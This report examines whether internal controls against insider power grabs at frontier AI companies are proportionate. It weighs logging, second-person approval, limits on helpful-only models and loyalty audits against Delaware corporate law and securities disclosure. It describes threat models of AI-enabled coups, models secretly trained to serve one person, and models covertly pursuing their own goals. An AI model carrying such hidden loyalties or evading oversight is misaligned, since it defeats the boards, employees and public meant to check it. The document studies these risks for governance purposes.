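# Controls against power grabs inside AI companies: are they proportionate?

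## The proposed controls and the test of proportionality

Frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable AI models, use those models before anyone else can, often for months. During that time, the company largely decides who may use a new model, for what purpose, and whether anyone keeps a record. Since 2025, several researchers have argued that this arrangement depends too much on the good character of a few people. They want the companies to adopt internal controls, meaning rules and technical measures that limit, record or review what insiders do with the models. An insider is anyone with privileged access, including the chief executive and the founders. The controls are meant to prevent power grabs, in which people use advanced AI to help them gain control of a state or other major institution by illegitimate means.

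There are obvious reasons to doubt that the proposed controls are proportionate. Executives already answer to boards, courts, regulators and, indirectly, voters. Controls on research take up researchers' time, and whoever runs the controls gains a kind of power too. Whether the controls are justified despite these doubts depends on exactly what they would require and on what counts as too much.

### What the proponents fear

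Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the case in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published in April 2025. They start from the fact that, in ordinary politics, even dictators depend on other people. An army needs soldiers who obey and a government needs officials who carry out instructions, and any of them may refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million, and that whoever leads such an undertaking has to convince the workforce that it is at least acceptable.

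AI that could do the same work would remove the need to convince anyone. An AI workforce that obeys a single leader is one of the three dangers the authors describe. Another is secret loyalty, where a model appears to work for the institution that uses it but has been deliberately trained to serve one person or group. In April 2025 the authors thought it would be very hard to train a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because doing so took so much technical labour, but they expected this to change once AI did most of the work of building AI.

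The remaining danger is that a few insiders might, for a long time, have sole access to AI that gives them far better help with strategy, persuasion, cyber operations and weapons research than anyone else in the country has. If everybody had the same help, rivals could keep one another in check, so the paper treats the imbalance as a greater concern than the capability.

All of this assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, which the models of early 2025 did not. There is little evidence on how likely someone would then be to make the attempt, so that is a matter of judgement. Still, more than one group shares the concern. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, reached it in *AI Behind Closed Doors* by studying "internal deployment", their term for making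 an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. They concentrated on two scenarios. In one, humans lose control of a model that covertly pursues goals of its own. In the other, a company builds up power that nobody outside notices until it disrupts democratic institutions.

### Why internal access matters more now

Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep more of their best work in-house for commercial reasons. A company that uses its strongest model to automate its own research pulls further ahead, and it reveals less to rivals if they never see the model. They thought some models might only ever be used inside the company.

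By November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were debating the same step for a different reason. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models, which were in use only inside the company that built them, could be released safely. They described these models as far more powerful than anything the two companies had released, and reported arguments over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Mills does not name the sources, but part of this difference in capability is publicly visible. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted mathematicians for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI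 model helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

Six days after that story, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing the pace of AI development. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had also delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks and, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), was moving more than 100 additional employees from model-building teams to safety and security work. News coverage did not separate the two decisions, but they differ a good deal for the present question, because the training delay concerns a model that does not exist yet, while the release pause leaves existing new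 models with the people who made them.

The employees who spoke to Mills feared models that humans cannot control, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety. These concerns were not about power grabs. But while holding a model back keeps a dangerous capability away from criminals and hostile states, it also leaves a small group of insiders as the only people who have it. Forethought treats this as a trade-off between the risk that a capability spreads and the risk that one actor captures it. It advises avoiding both extremes. When a capability is too dangerous to publish, it says, several independent and trusted parties should have it and monitor its use.

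An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility covers its own use of its models. The company has announced one limit on that use. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. As described, the wait applies only to capability research, so a chief executive could use the new model for another purpose on the first day.

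Suppose, for example, that the chief executive of a frontier AI company asks to use an unreleased model to plan a political campaign, with no log of the sessions and a large share of the company's computing power. According to Forethought's analysis, chief executives could demand unmonitored access by citing productivity or legal liability, and senior figures can steer computing power to their own projects. The analysis also lists political campaigning among the uses of very capable AI that might be dangerous if only one actor had it.

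The case is difficult because so much of it looks normal. Campaigning is lawful, chief executives direct company resources every day, and the engineer who receives the request may simply think the boss is impatient. Forethought concedes that some misuse shades into legal activity, such as lobbying, and may show up only as a pattern across many sessions.

### Five groups of controls

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote for governments and armed forces as well as companies, and they acknowledge that they do not know which rules would work best. The measures they propose within companies fall into five groups, each of which affects a chief executive differently from an ordinary researcher.

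**Logging and review of internal use.** The company records what its staff do with its models, and reviewers later search the records for suspicious patterns, taking each user's role and duties into account. A researcher who asks a model to find security holes in the company's own systems doesn't need permission, but may have to explain the work afterwards if it was unrelated to their job. Under this control, the chief executive may not have private sessions with the models, and the campaign request breaks that rule. The rule does little good, though, if the reviewers report only to the person under review. For powerful capabilities that a company does not share, Forethought therefore wants several trusted parties to see the logs and transcripts. The controls need administrators to read logs, approve requests or commission audits, and those people have to be found.

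**Second-person approval and separation of duties.** Prior approval is stricter than logging because a second person must consent before anything happens. Under the proposal, it would apply to access to models without safeguards and, as an alternative to logging, to research that could serve good or bad ends. Projects that use a great deal of computing power would need more signatures and closer review. Separation of duties means that different teams control different stages of a model's development and several people review the code, so that nobody can take a model from raw data to finished system alone. Engineers already review one another's code routinely, so for many researchers the main change would be waiting for signatures before a large or sensitive experiment. The change would be bigger for the chief executive, who could no longer make exceptions on personal authority.

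Forethought proposes the extra signatures for AI research, where large computing budgets could produce models with secret loyalties. It does not propose them for political work, but extending them to the campaign request would be a small change. One advantage is that the requirement would depend on the amount of computing power, which anyone can measure, so the people asked to sign would not first have to decide whether a campaign plan is sinister.

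**Limits on helpful-only models.** A helpful-only model is trained to comply with any request. Companies have legitimate uses for one, such as measuring how dangerous a model's capabilities are. There are three proposed ways to contain the risk: make such models available only through an interface that logs and monitors use, require several people's permission, or stop training them. The limits matter because they protect another proposed rule, that a company's AI should not help executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders. Even if an ordinary model could be trained to refuse such requests, executives with access to a helpful-only version could use that instead.

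Under this control, an executive has to ask for access like anybody else. Forethought insists that security has to hold against the most senior insiders, because they could demand the necessary permissions. Researchers may have more reason to object. Technical staff constantly "fine-tune" models, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, and any fine-tuning can in principle produce a version that ignores the original rules. A limit strict enough to prevent this would heavily restrict their everyday work. Forethought offers no solution and calls for more research.

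Audits for secret loyalties examine the model itself for hidden objectives, whereas logs and signatures track what people do. To do this well, auditors need the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code, its change history and other records. The company would also take a digital fingerprint of each model right after training and store it in several safe places, so that people could later check that nobody had altered the model. Researchers would have to keep records that an outsider could follow. The executive would have to open the company's most valuable secrets to auditors checking whether the model secretly serves anyone, including the executive. Forethought prefers independent outside auditors for that reason. If a company refuses them full access, the fallback is to give full access to an internal team and partial access to an external one.

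An audit would not help with the campaign request, because the model in that case may have no secret loyalty and may just be very good at doing what the chief executive asks.

**Sharing information and access with outsiders.** Under the proposal, companies would disclose what their models can do, including internal models, as well as who uses them, for what, and with how much computing power. Where full publication would be unsafe, the information should go at least to a significant number of employees, officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as the state institutes that test AI. The proposal also sets a demanding standard for sharing capabilities, since trusted outsiders should get the same level of access as the company's executives. Researchers stand to gain from these measures, which also include protection for whistleblowers and continued access to the best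 research models for staff on several teams. The executive would lose exclusivity, which was the main purpose of the request in the campaign case.

Something close to this already exists. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access, and that a White House accord has recommended similar steps across the industry. How much this would help depends on how far employees' access falls short of executives'. An evaluator who sees what employees see would notice a good deal of misuse by employees. But an unlogged session that the chief executive hides from the staff would presumably be hidden from the evaluator too, which is why the proposal is to give evaluators the same access as executives.

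Proponents also differ on how many people should have access. Stix and colleagues recommend tiered access based on need and possibly security clearance, with a dedicated board and team to oversee internal use. Tiered access is sound practice against theft, but it also reduces the number of people who could notice something odd. Forethought, by contrast, wants to spread access across teams. If a company tightened security around its best model and did nothing else, its chief executive could be less constrained than before.

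### The test of proportionality

Proportionality is the standard test constitutional lawyers use to judge whether a restriction goes too far. It derives from the Prussian administrative courts of the late nineteenth century, which allowed the police to do only what was necessary to prevent danger. After the Second World War, the German Federal Constitutional Court developed this into a general test for laws that limit basic rights, and courts in Canada, Israel, South Africa and much of Europe adopted versions of it. In an early landmark, the Pharmacy judgment of 1958, the German court struck down Bavaria's restriction on licences for new pharmacies. Bavaria had defended the restriction as a way to protect public health. The court accepted that this was a weighty aim, but held that the state could achieve it by less restrictive means.

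Assuming that the aim is legitimate, as the prevention of an illegitimate seizure of power surely is, the test has three parts:

1. Suitability: the measure must actually help to achieve the aim.
2. Necessity: no milder measure would achieve the aim equally well.
3. Balance: the harm the measure does must not outweigh the good it achieves.

Judges designed the proportionality test for limits that the state places on people's rights, so it applies only loosely here. A company that logs its chief executive's use of its own model is not a state, and no constitution gives anyone a right to use computing power without being logged. A control that failed the test might be unwise, but it would not be unlawful for that reason. Most frontier companies are in the United States, where courts do not apply the test as a general standard. This report uses it to organize the arguments and show what each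 side has to prove. The test would fit better if governments made the controls compulsory, as Forethought recommends.

Few critics have argued against these controls at length, so the strongest version of their case is partly a reconstruction. The claim that existing law is enough is an objection under the necessity test. If company law, securities regulation and democratic institutions would already stop or expose the campaign request, new controls would add a burden with no benefit. But the test requires the alternative to be equally effective, so critics must show more than that some law forbids the abuse. They must show that the law would work about as well as the control, and early enough to matter, against a chief executive who has asked for no record.

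Slower research and new power for administrators belong under the balance part of the test. Both drawbacks can be large even if existing law turns out to have many gaps. Balance is the hardest of the three parts to settle by argument because these drawbacks must be weighed against a harm that would be enormous and whose probability nobody knows.

A different objection to the controls' suitability is that the people they are meant to bind can remove them. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this might happen when safeguards become inconvenient. Forethought agrees, but thinks the safeguards would still help.

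The test applies to one control and one kind of insider at a time, so neither critics nor proponents have to accept or reject all five groups together. If a log that independent people actually read would deter the campaign request as reliably as a veto, the veto is harsher than it needs to be. Prior approval might be excessive for a researcher's tenth fine-tuning run of the week but reasonable for a chief executive who wants to use a large part of the company's computing power in secret.

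## Whether corporate law already restrains executives

Company law already binds every chief executive, so it is the obvious milder alternative to internal controls to consider. A corporate lawyer could argue that it is enough. A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive at any time. Directors and officers owe the company enforceable duties, and an executive who uses its most valuable asset for private ends breaches them. Shareholders who suspect a breach can inspect the company's records and sue. Specialist judges hear these cases without a jury, and in an emergency they can order an executive to stop within days. Executives know this, which helps to explain why so few of them attempt such a breach. On this view, logging a chief executive's every session with a model would only add paperwork and distrust.

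The argument that corporate law already restrains executives has to hold for the chief executive's unlogged campaign request. Delaware law would usually govern that request, because Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both Delaware companies, although they operate from San Francisco.

### Care, loyalty and business judgment

Directors and officers of a Delaware company owe it two fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before making decisions. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit rather than their own.

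Judges seldom second-guess the merits of a business decision. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly thought the decision was good for the company, and the challenger has to show otherwise. The rule exists because companies must take risks, and a judge who sees a gamble only after it has failed would be tempted to punish it. Delaware also lets companies spare their directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. In practice, then, loyalty is the duty an executive has to worry about.

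If the chief executive in the example wants to run for office or put a friend in office, that is a plain breach of the duty of loyalty. The business judgment rule does not apply when the person deciding has a personal stake, so the chief executive would have to prove that the arrangement was fair to the company or that disinterested people had approved it knowing the facts.

But the chief executive might instead say that the campaign is meant to elect legislators who favour light regulation of AI. The sessions, the computing power and the plan could be the same in both cases. American companies may lawfully spend money on politics, and the business judgment rule would protect a board that approved the plan as good for business. An ambitious executive therefore has good reason to describe the project this way, and may sincerely believe the description.

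In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company with a long record of safety violations, Delaware's Court of Chancery treated it as disloyal for managers to knowingly break the law, even to make the company money. Vote-rigging would therefore be a breach of loyalty even if shareholders gained from it. Managers' legal duties do much less to restrain the early stages of a power grab, many of which may be legal.

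### The duty to keep watch

None of this helps unless the board finds out. Since 1996, Delaware judges have required directors to make some effort to find out. This oversight duty is named after Caremark, a healthcare company that got into trouble over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* traces how the duty has grown since then and examines what it means for companies whose AI improves itself.

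The Delaware Supreme Court made oversight part of the duty of loyalty in Stone v. Ritter (2006). Directors can breach that duty by completely failing to set up a reasonable system for bringing risks to the board's attention, or by having one and knowingly ignoring the warning signs ("red flags"). Either way, the plaintiff must show bad faith, so a board that was merely slow or naive has not breached the duty.

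Few suits met that standard until 2019, when the court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no set time to discuss the subject. The court held in that case, Marchand v. Barnhill, that directors need a board-level system for "mission critical" risks, meaning those central to the company's business. In 2021 a Chancery judge allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors. The plaintiffs alleged that the directors had no adequate way of hearing about aircraft safety and disregarded the warnings that did reach them.

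It was unclear whether officers also owed the duty until 2023, when the Court of Chancery ruled in a suit over sexual harassment at McDonald's that they do. Officers must watch the parts of the company they are responsible for, which for a chief executive is the whole company, and report red flags to the board.

In the campaign case, the duty is most effective if someone speaks up. An officer in charge of security who learns that the chief executive wants unlogged sessions must tell the board, and directors who hear this and deliberately do nothing risk liability. The engineer who sets up the access is not an officer and has no such duty. If the chief executive approaches only the engineer, the directors may never receive a warning that they could be liable for ignoring.

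The other route, for boards with no system at all, looks less promising for a plaintiff because a judge would have to accept that insider misuse of models is a mission-critical risk. According to the Stanford analysis, safety and controllability are a plausible candidate at companies that depend on self-improving AI, but no court has yet held this. Delaware courts have been cautious with software. They dismissed an oversight suit against the directors of SolarWinds, whose updates hackers had used to break into thousands of customers' systems, because the plaintiffs had not shown bad faith. Judges also defer to a board's choice of system as long as a reasonable one exists. A company with a safety committee and regular reports could probably satisfy the duty even if it didn't log the chief executive's own sessions with its models.

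### Inspecting the records and suing

When an executive wrongs the company, the claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to pursue it. A shareholder can take over the claim in a derivative suit, though any damages still go to the company. To do so, the shareholder must show with specific facts that at least half of the directors could not judge the matter impartially, and must do this before the court has ordered the company to hand over evidence.

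Shareholders therefore usually begin by inspecting the company's books and records. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute entitles them to do this for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The Blue Bell plaintiff built much of the case on board minutes in which food safety hardly appeared.

In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), an act passed partly in response to fears that companies would move their legal home to another state. The law firm Simpson Thacher, in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds the Validity of Senate Bill 21* (2026), welcomes the act as a limit on "vexatious" demands for records. Section 220 now lists what counts as books and records, chiefly the charter and bylaws, board minutes, materials that went to the board, and annual financial statements. To get anything else, a shareholder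 generally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential. Emails, chat messages and logs of model use are not on the list.

The same act created "safe harbours", approval procedures that protect a deal involving a conflict of interest from later challenge. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to have deals with controlling shareholders approved by an informed committee of disinterested directors, by disinterested minority shareholders, or by both. If a deal meets the conditions, a court cannot block it or award damages against the directors, officers or controlling shareholders involved.

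An investor in Clearway Energy challenged the act in a lawsuit over a $117 million asset purchase involving the company's controlling shareholder. The investor argued that the act unlawfully cut back the court's powers and wiped out existing claims (Mondaq, *SB 21 Survives*). Clearway's lawyers replied that the act only set the framework for deciding such claims (Insurance Journal, *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State’s Business Law*, 2026). In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld both the safe harbours and their application to past deals. Bell, Kristy and colleagues, in *Open for Business*, see the ruling as part of a wider effort by the state's judges and legislators to stop companies from leaving.

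The safe harbours have a limited effect on the campaign request because they depend on informed approval, so a chief executive who conceals the project gets no protection from them. They also give the executive a reason to tell disinterested directors beforehand, which is close to the prior approval that proponents of controls want. The new inspection rules weaken the restraint on executives more, because they favour records of what the board did, whereas a chief executive who misuses a model would leave traces, if any, in systems that the board never sees.

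### Whom the duties protect, and when

Fiduciary duties protect the company and its shareholders. Citizens deprived of a fair election have no claim under them, and shareholders might profit from a power grab, since a company with allies in government can expect contracts and lenient regulators. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, cites tobacco, asbestos and opioids as cases in which companies profited from new products without ever making up for the harm they caused. Strine concludes that society, rather than the companies themselves, must decide how far companies may use AI.

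Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, which narrows this gap a little. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and SoftwareSeni's *Can AI Governance Survive the Public Markets* puts the minimum holding at 2% of the company or $2 million in stock. Many investment funds could meet that threshold at a company as large as Anthropic. Proving a breach would be harder, because directors who must balance several interests have more ways to justify their decisions.

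Suits also tend to come late. The judge in the Boeing case ruled two and a half years after the second of two crashes that together killed 346 people, and the ruling only allowed the suit to continue. Delaware judges can move much faster when someone asks for an injunction (an order to stop), so a shareholder who heard about the campaign in its first week would have a real remedy.

The threat of a lawsuit can deter ordinary fraud long before anyone sues, because the wrongdoer expects the courts to be there afterwards. It is less likely to deter a chief executive who expects to end up in control of the government. It might still deter the executive's helpers, such as a finance chief or a friendly director, who can't be sure that the plan will succeed and would face the consequences if it failed. This is probably the most that company law can do to prevent a power grab, and it depends on the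 plan needing such people. Forethought worries that AI could take over their work.

The lack of evidence is a more basic weakness than either of these. Missing records can help a plaintiff who accuses directors of neglect, as the Blue Bell minutes did, but they do not help prove what a chief executive asked a model to do. If no log of those requests exists, shareholders will have few specific facts to plead, and a judge will probably dismiss their suit early. The law forbids at least some versions of the campaign, but courts depend on someone else to discover it.

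### Whether the oversight duty itself calls for controls

The oversight cases may also support internal controls. *The Ungovernable Machine* recommends requiring human approval before an AI system takes sensitive actions, isolating it from other systems, and keeping logs that nobody can alter, and argues that leaving these out is a design choice. Directors who hear that a design choice will make a system impossible to monitor, and go ahead without demanding adequate controls, come close to the bad faith that plaintiffs normally struggle to show.

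The analysis concerns AI that modifies itself, but it extends fairly easily to misuse by insiders. If directors need a system for learning about the company's central risks, and misuse by senior insiders is one of those risks, then a log that the chief executive cannot switch off is an obvious part of that system. A critic who relies on the oversight duty can hardly object to logging in itself.

The critic can still object to the rest. Boards choose their own systems, and the Stanford analysis accepts that lacking any particular control is not in itself a breach. The oversight duty supports having some independent channel for telling directors about misuse. It gives much weaker support for requiring a second signature on sensitive requests, or for giving outside auditors full access to a model's training data. Fan and Nguyen want legislators to amend corporate law to require AI start-ups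 to have a board-level safety committee, which would be redundant if the oversight duty already guaranteed one.

A lawsuit is therefore a poor substitute for a log under the necessity test, because it would usually need the log to succeed. Corporate law is a more plausible substitute for the heavier controls. If directors reliably saw what the chief executive did with unreleased models, their power to dismiss the executive and the threat of liability might be enough, without a veto on individual requests. That depends on whether directors would use their power and whether it would work if they did.

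### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not having been "consistently candid" with it. The board did not need investors' consent. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later traced the decision to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety.

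*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes the reversal to Microsoft and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. OpenAI had protected its board from profit-seeking shareholders, but not from what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", such as employees and partners with a large stake in the company's future profits. The chapter predicts that the same pressure will pull Anthropic away from its mission.

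The episode shows that a board can have full legal authority to remove a chief executive and still be unable to make the removal last. It is only one case, and the directors weakened their position by giving staff little more than a vague phrase as an explanation. Directors who could have shown employees a transcript of the chief executive planning to capture a government would have stood a much better chance. This is another reason to think the power to dismiss works best alongside a log.

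In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operation into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of it. A memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. It also allows the foundation's Safety and Security Committee to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

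The foundation could formally stop Altman at any time. But many of its directors also sit on the commercial company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made partial exceptions for two foundation directors. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the commercial board.

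The power to halt a release would not stop the campaign request, because the chief executive does not want to release the model. The committee's wider authority over safety procedures might cover internal use, if its members knew about an executive's private sessions and treated them as a safety matter. Under OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities, the chief executive or someone the company designates instead decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

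The other party to the memorandum is a public official, the attorney general, who could object on the public's behalf, without owning shares, if the foundation turned out not to have real control. Ordinary company law has no equivalent. The arrangement may not be permanent, however. A commentator told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask to change the 2025 agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, and added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

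### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, splits control between two groups. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees elect and can remove four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders, who include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

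Anthropic's founders vote through a single share that belongs to a company they own together. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the votes of the public shares. The share disappears once the company that owns it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days. Anthropic warns investors that until then, holders of the public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

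Founder control of this kind is common. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) reports that SpaceX also had a separate class for Elon Musk and a small group when it listed in June 2026. The common argument that shareholders can replace a board that fails to restrain its chief executive is weak at such companies. Shareholders can still sue, and securities law imposes disclosure duties on listed companies.

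At Anthropic, the trust is the safeguard against a chief executive determined to take control of the company's resources. It elects four directors, a majority of the full board, who could in principle dismiss Amodei. If they refused, the trustees could replace them. Amodei cannot block this with the founders' share, which carries no vote on those four seats and which he could not vote alone anyway. Shareholders at an ordinary founder-controlled company have no comparable power.

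Several details weaken Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as a check on executives. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust's 2023 design gave them a right to advance notice of certain key board actions, as Anthropic's outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). A chief executive's private use of a model is not a board action, so it would not trigger the notice.

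Vacant board seats also matter. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had filled only three of its four seats in early October 2026, and the other three directors included both Amodeis. The chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. A vote on his own dismissal would presumably be a conflict, but a vote on whether to log executives' use of models might not. The agreement that governs the trust was not public at the time.

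The trustees' independence is also open to question. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the law professor Kevin Frazier described the arrangement to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Because the trust controls the board, stock-exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reports that the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee. But both members of the board's safety and risk committee are outsiders: the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

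Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members come from global health, national security, central banking and physics. Their expertise may be more useful than AI safety expertise for spotting a power grab, which takes political judgement at least as much as knowledge of machine learning.

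Before the listing, a large majority of investors could also dismiss the trustees. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) describes this "kill switch" and defends it, arguing that guardians with power over investors can harm both the investors and the mission. The older post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* used OpenAI's crisis to warn more broadly that the real distribution of power in an AI company may not match its documents. No one has yet tested Anthropic's structure in a comparable fight.

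### What happens when staff matter less

At OpenAI, employees decided the outcome when about 700 of them threatened to leave unless the board brought back the chief executive it had fired. Employees with valuable shares may side with whoever seems most likely to make those shares worth more, so they are an unreliable check on executives. They are still a partial check, because a chief executive who wanted help with a coup would have to worry that the same employees might leave in opposition.

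The threat of a staff walkout weakens as AI does more of the work. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and as a claim that the company will otherwise lose to its rivals. If the plan succeeds, a walkout will hurt the company much less than it would have hurt OpenAI in 2023.

This change partly helps boards, because directors could dismiss a popular chief executive without risking the loss of the whole company to a competitor, and the manoeuvre that saved Altman might fail. But it also frees the chief executive from depending on employees' consent. Which effect is greater would depend on practical matters that corporate law hardly addresses, such as whose instructions the AI systems follow on the day of the dismissal. If the chief executive personally holds the credentials to the models and the computing power, the directors need someone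 able and willing to cut off that access, and a company with an AI workforce may have few such people. Extending separation of duties to those credentials would make a lawful dismissal easier to enforce.

Anthropic's employees, apart from the founders, are to receive special shares that let them vote on certain limited matters. These votes will keep their legal force when the employees' labour loses its value. But the employee vote can help the founders overrule the trust, and if the workforce shrinks, that vote will belong to a smaller group of people hired by executives.

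## Whether securities regulation already exposes misuse

Company law can punish a disloyal chief executive, but only after somebody finds out. One objection, again partly a reconstruction, is that securities regulation fills that gap, because it works mainly by making companies disclose information. A listed company has to tell investors the facts that matter to them. Its chief executive certifies the accounts and can go to prison for certifying false ones. Outside auditors test the systems behind the accounts, and an employee who reports a fraud to the regulator may collect millions of dollars. A chief executive who diverted computing power to a private political project would have to deceive all of these people, so on this view another set of controls would add little.

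*The LLM Public Offering* (2026), from WJLTA, a law and technology journal at the University of Washington, comes close to this position. It argues that AI developers funded their growth privately and so escaped the disclosure and public accountability that come with registering shares. If that is right, a stock-market listing should achieve much of what proponents want from internal controls.

### What the rules require

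A company whose shares trade on an American exchange files annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator. It must also file a current report, usually within four business days of certain events, such as the departure of a chief executive or a material cyberattack. Anyone can read these reports online. The SEC can fine a company that files a false report and can ask a court to bar the responsible executives from running a listed company.

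Whether securities regulation exposes misuse depends largely on materiality. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. It added in 1988 that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both how likely it is and how much it would matter. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that an error below 5% of profit is immaterial. SEC staff warned in 1999 that this is only a first step, and that a smaller error can be material if, for example, it hides an unlawful transaction.

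The objection overstates what companies must disclose. They must answer the specific questions on the SEC's forms and avoid half-truths, but no rule requires them to publish every material fact as it arises. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that pure silence, even about facts investors would want to know, does not violate the main anti-fraud rule's ban on misleading statements.

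The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made executives personally responsible for their company's financial reports. Under section 302, the chief executive and the finance chief must certify each annual and quarterly report. They must also certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud, however small, by managers or by others with a significant role in the company's financial controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison. Section 404 requires managers to state in each annual report whether the controls over financial reporting work, and larger companies must also include a separate opinion from an outside auditor. A weak control tends to alarm investors, and although it is not an offence in itself, the SEC has fined companies that left one unrepaired for years.

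Rule 10b-5, the anti-fraud rule, forbids deception in connection with buying or selling securities. The SEC can seek fines and the return of profits, prosecutors can seek prison sentences, and investors can sue for their losses.

The SEC pays whistleblowers. Someone who volunteers original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected, and the agency has paid out more than $2 billion since Congress created the programme in 2010. Tips go to the SEC in confidence. An employer that retaliates may have to reinstate the whistleblower and pay double the lost wages.

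### Which developers they cover

The anti-fraud rule and the whistleblower awards apply to private companies too. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, and its founder with deceiving investors. Private companies also may not stop their staff from talking to the SEC, and in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's employment agreements did this. But with minor exceptions, only companies that have sold shares to the public must provide the periodic and current reports, the certifications and the reports on controls.

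By December 2026, most of the leading American developers were publicly traded or belonged to a publicly traded parent. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and Meta builds its own models. xAI belongs to SpaceX, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted just before SpaceX listed. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after the company and a few existing shareholders sold 980 million of them at $83 each, a price announced the day before (Anthropic, 2026). The offering raised about $81 billion, the most ever, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

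OpenAI is the main exception. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported in June 2026 that the company, then valued at $852 billion, had sent the SEC a confidential draft filing for an IPO. It had not listed by early December. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge how well such companies are governed because the companies are "not required to make very much public".

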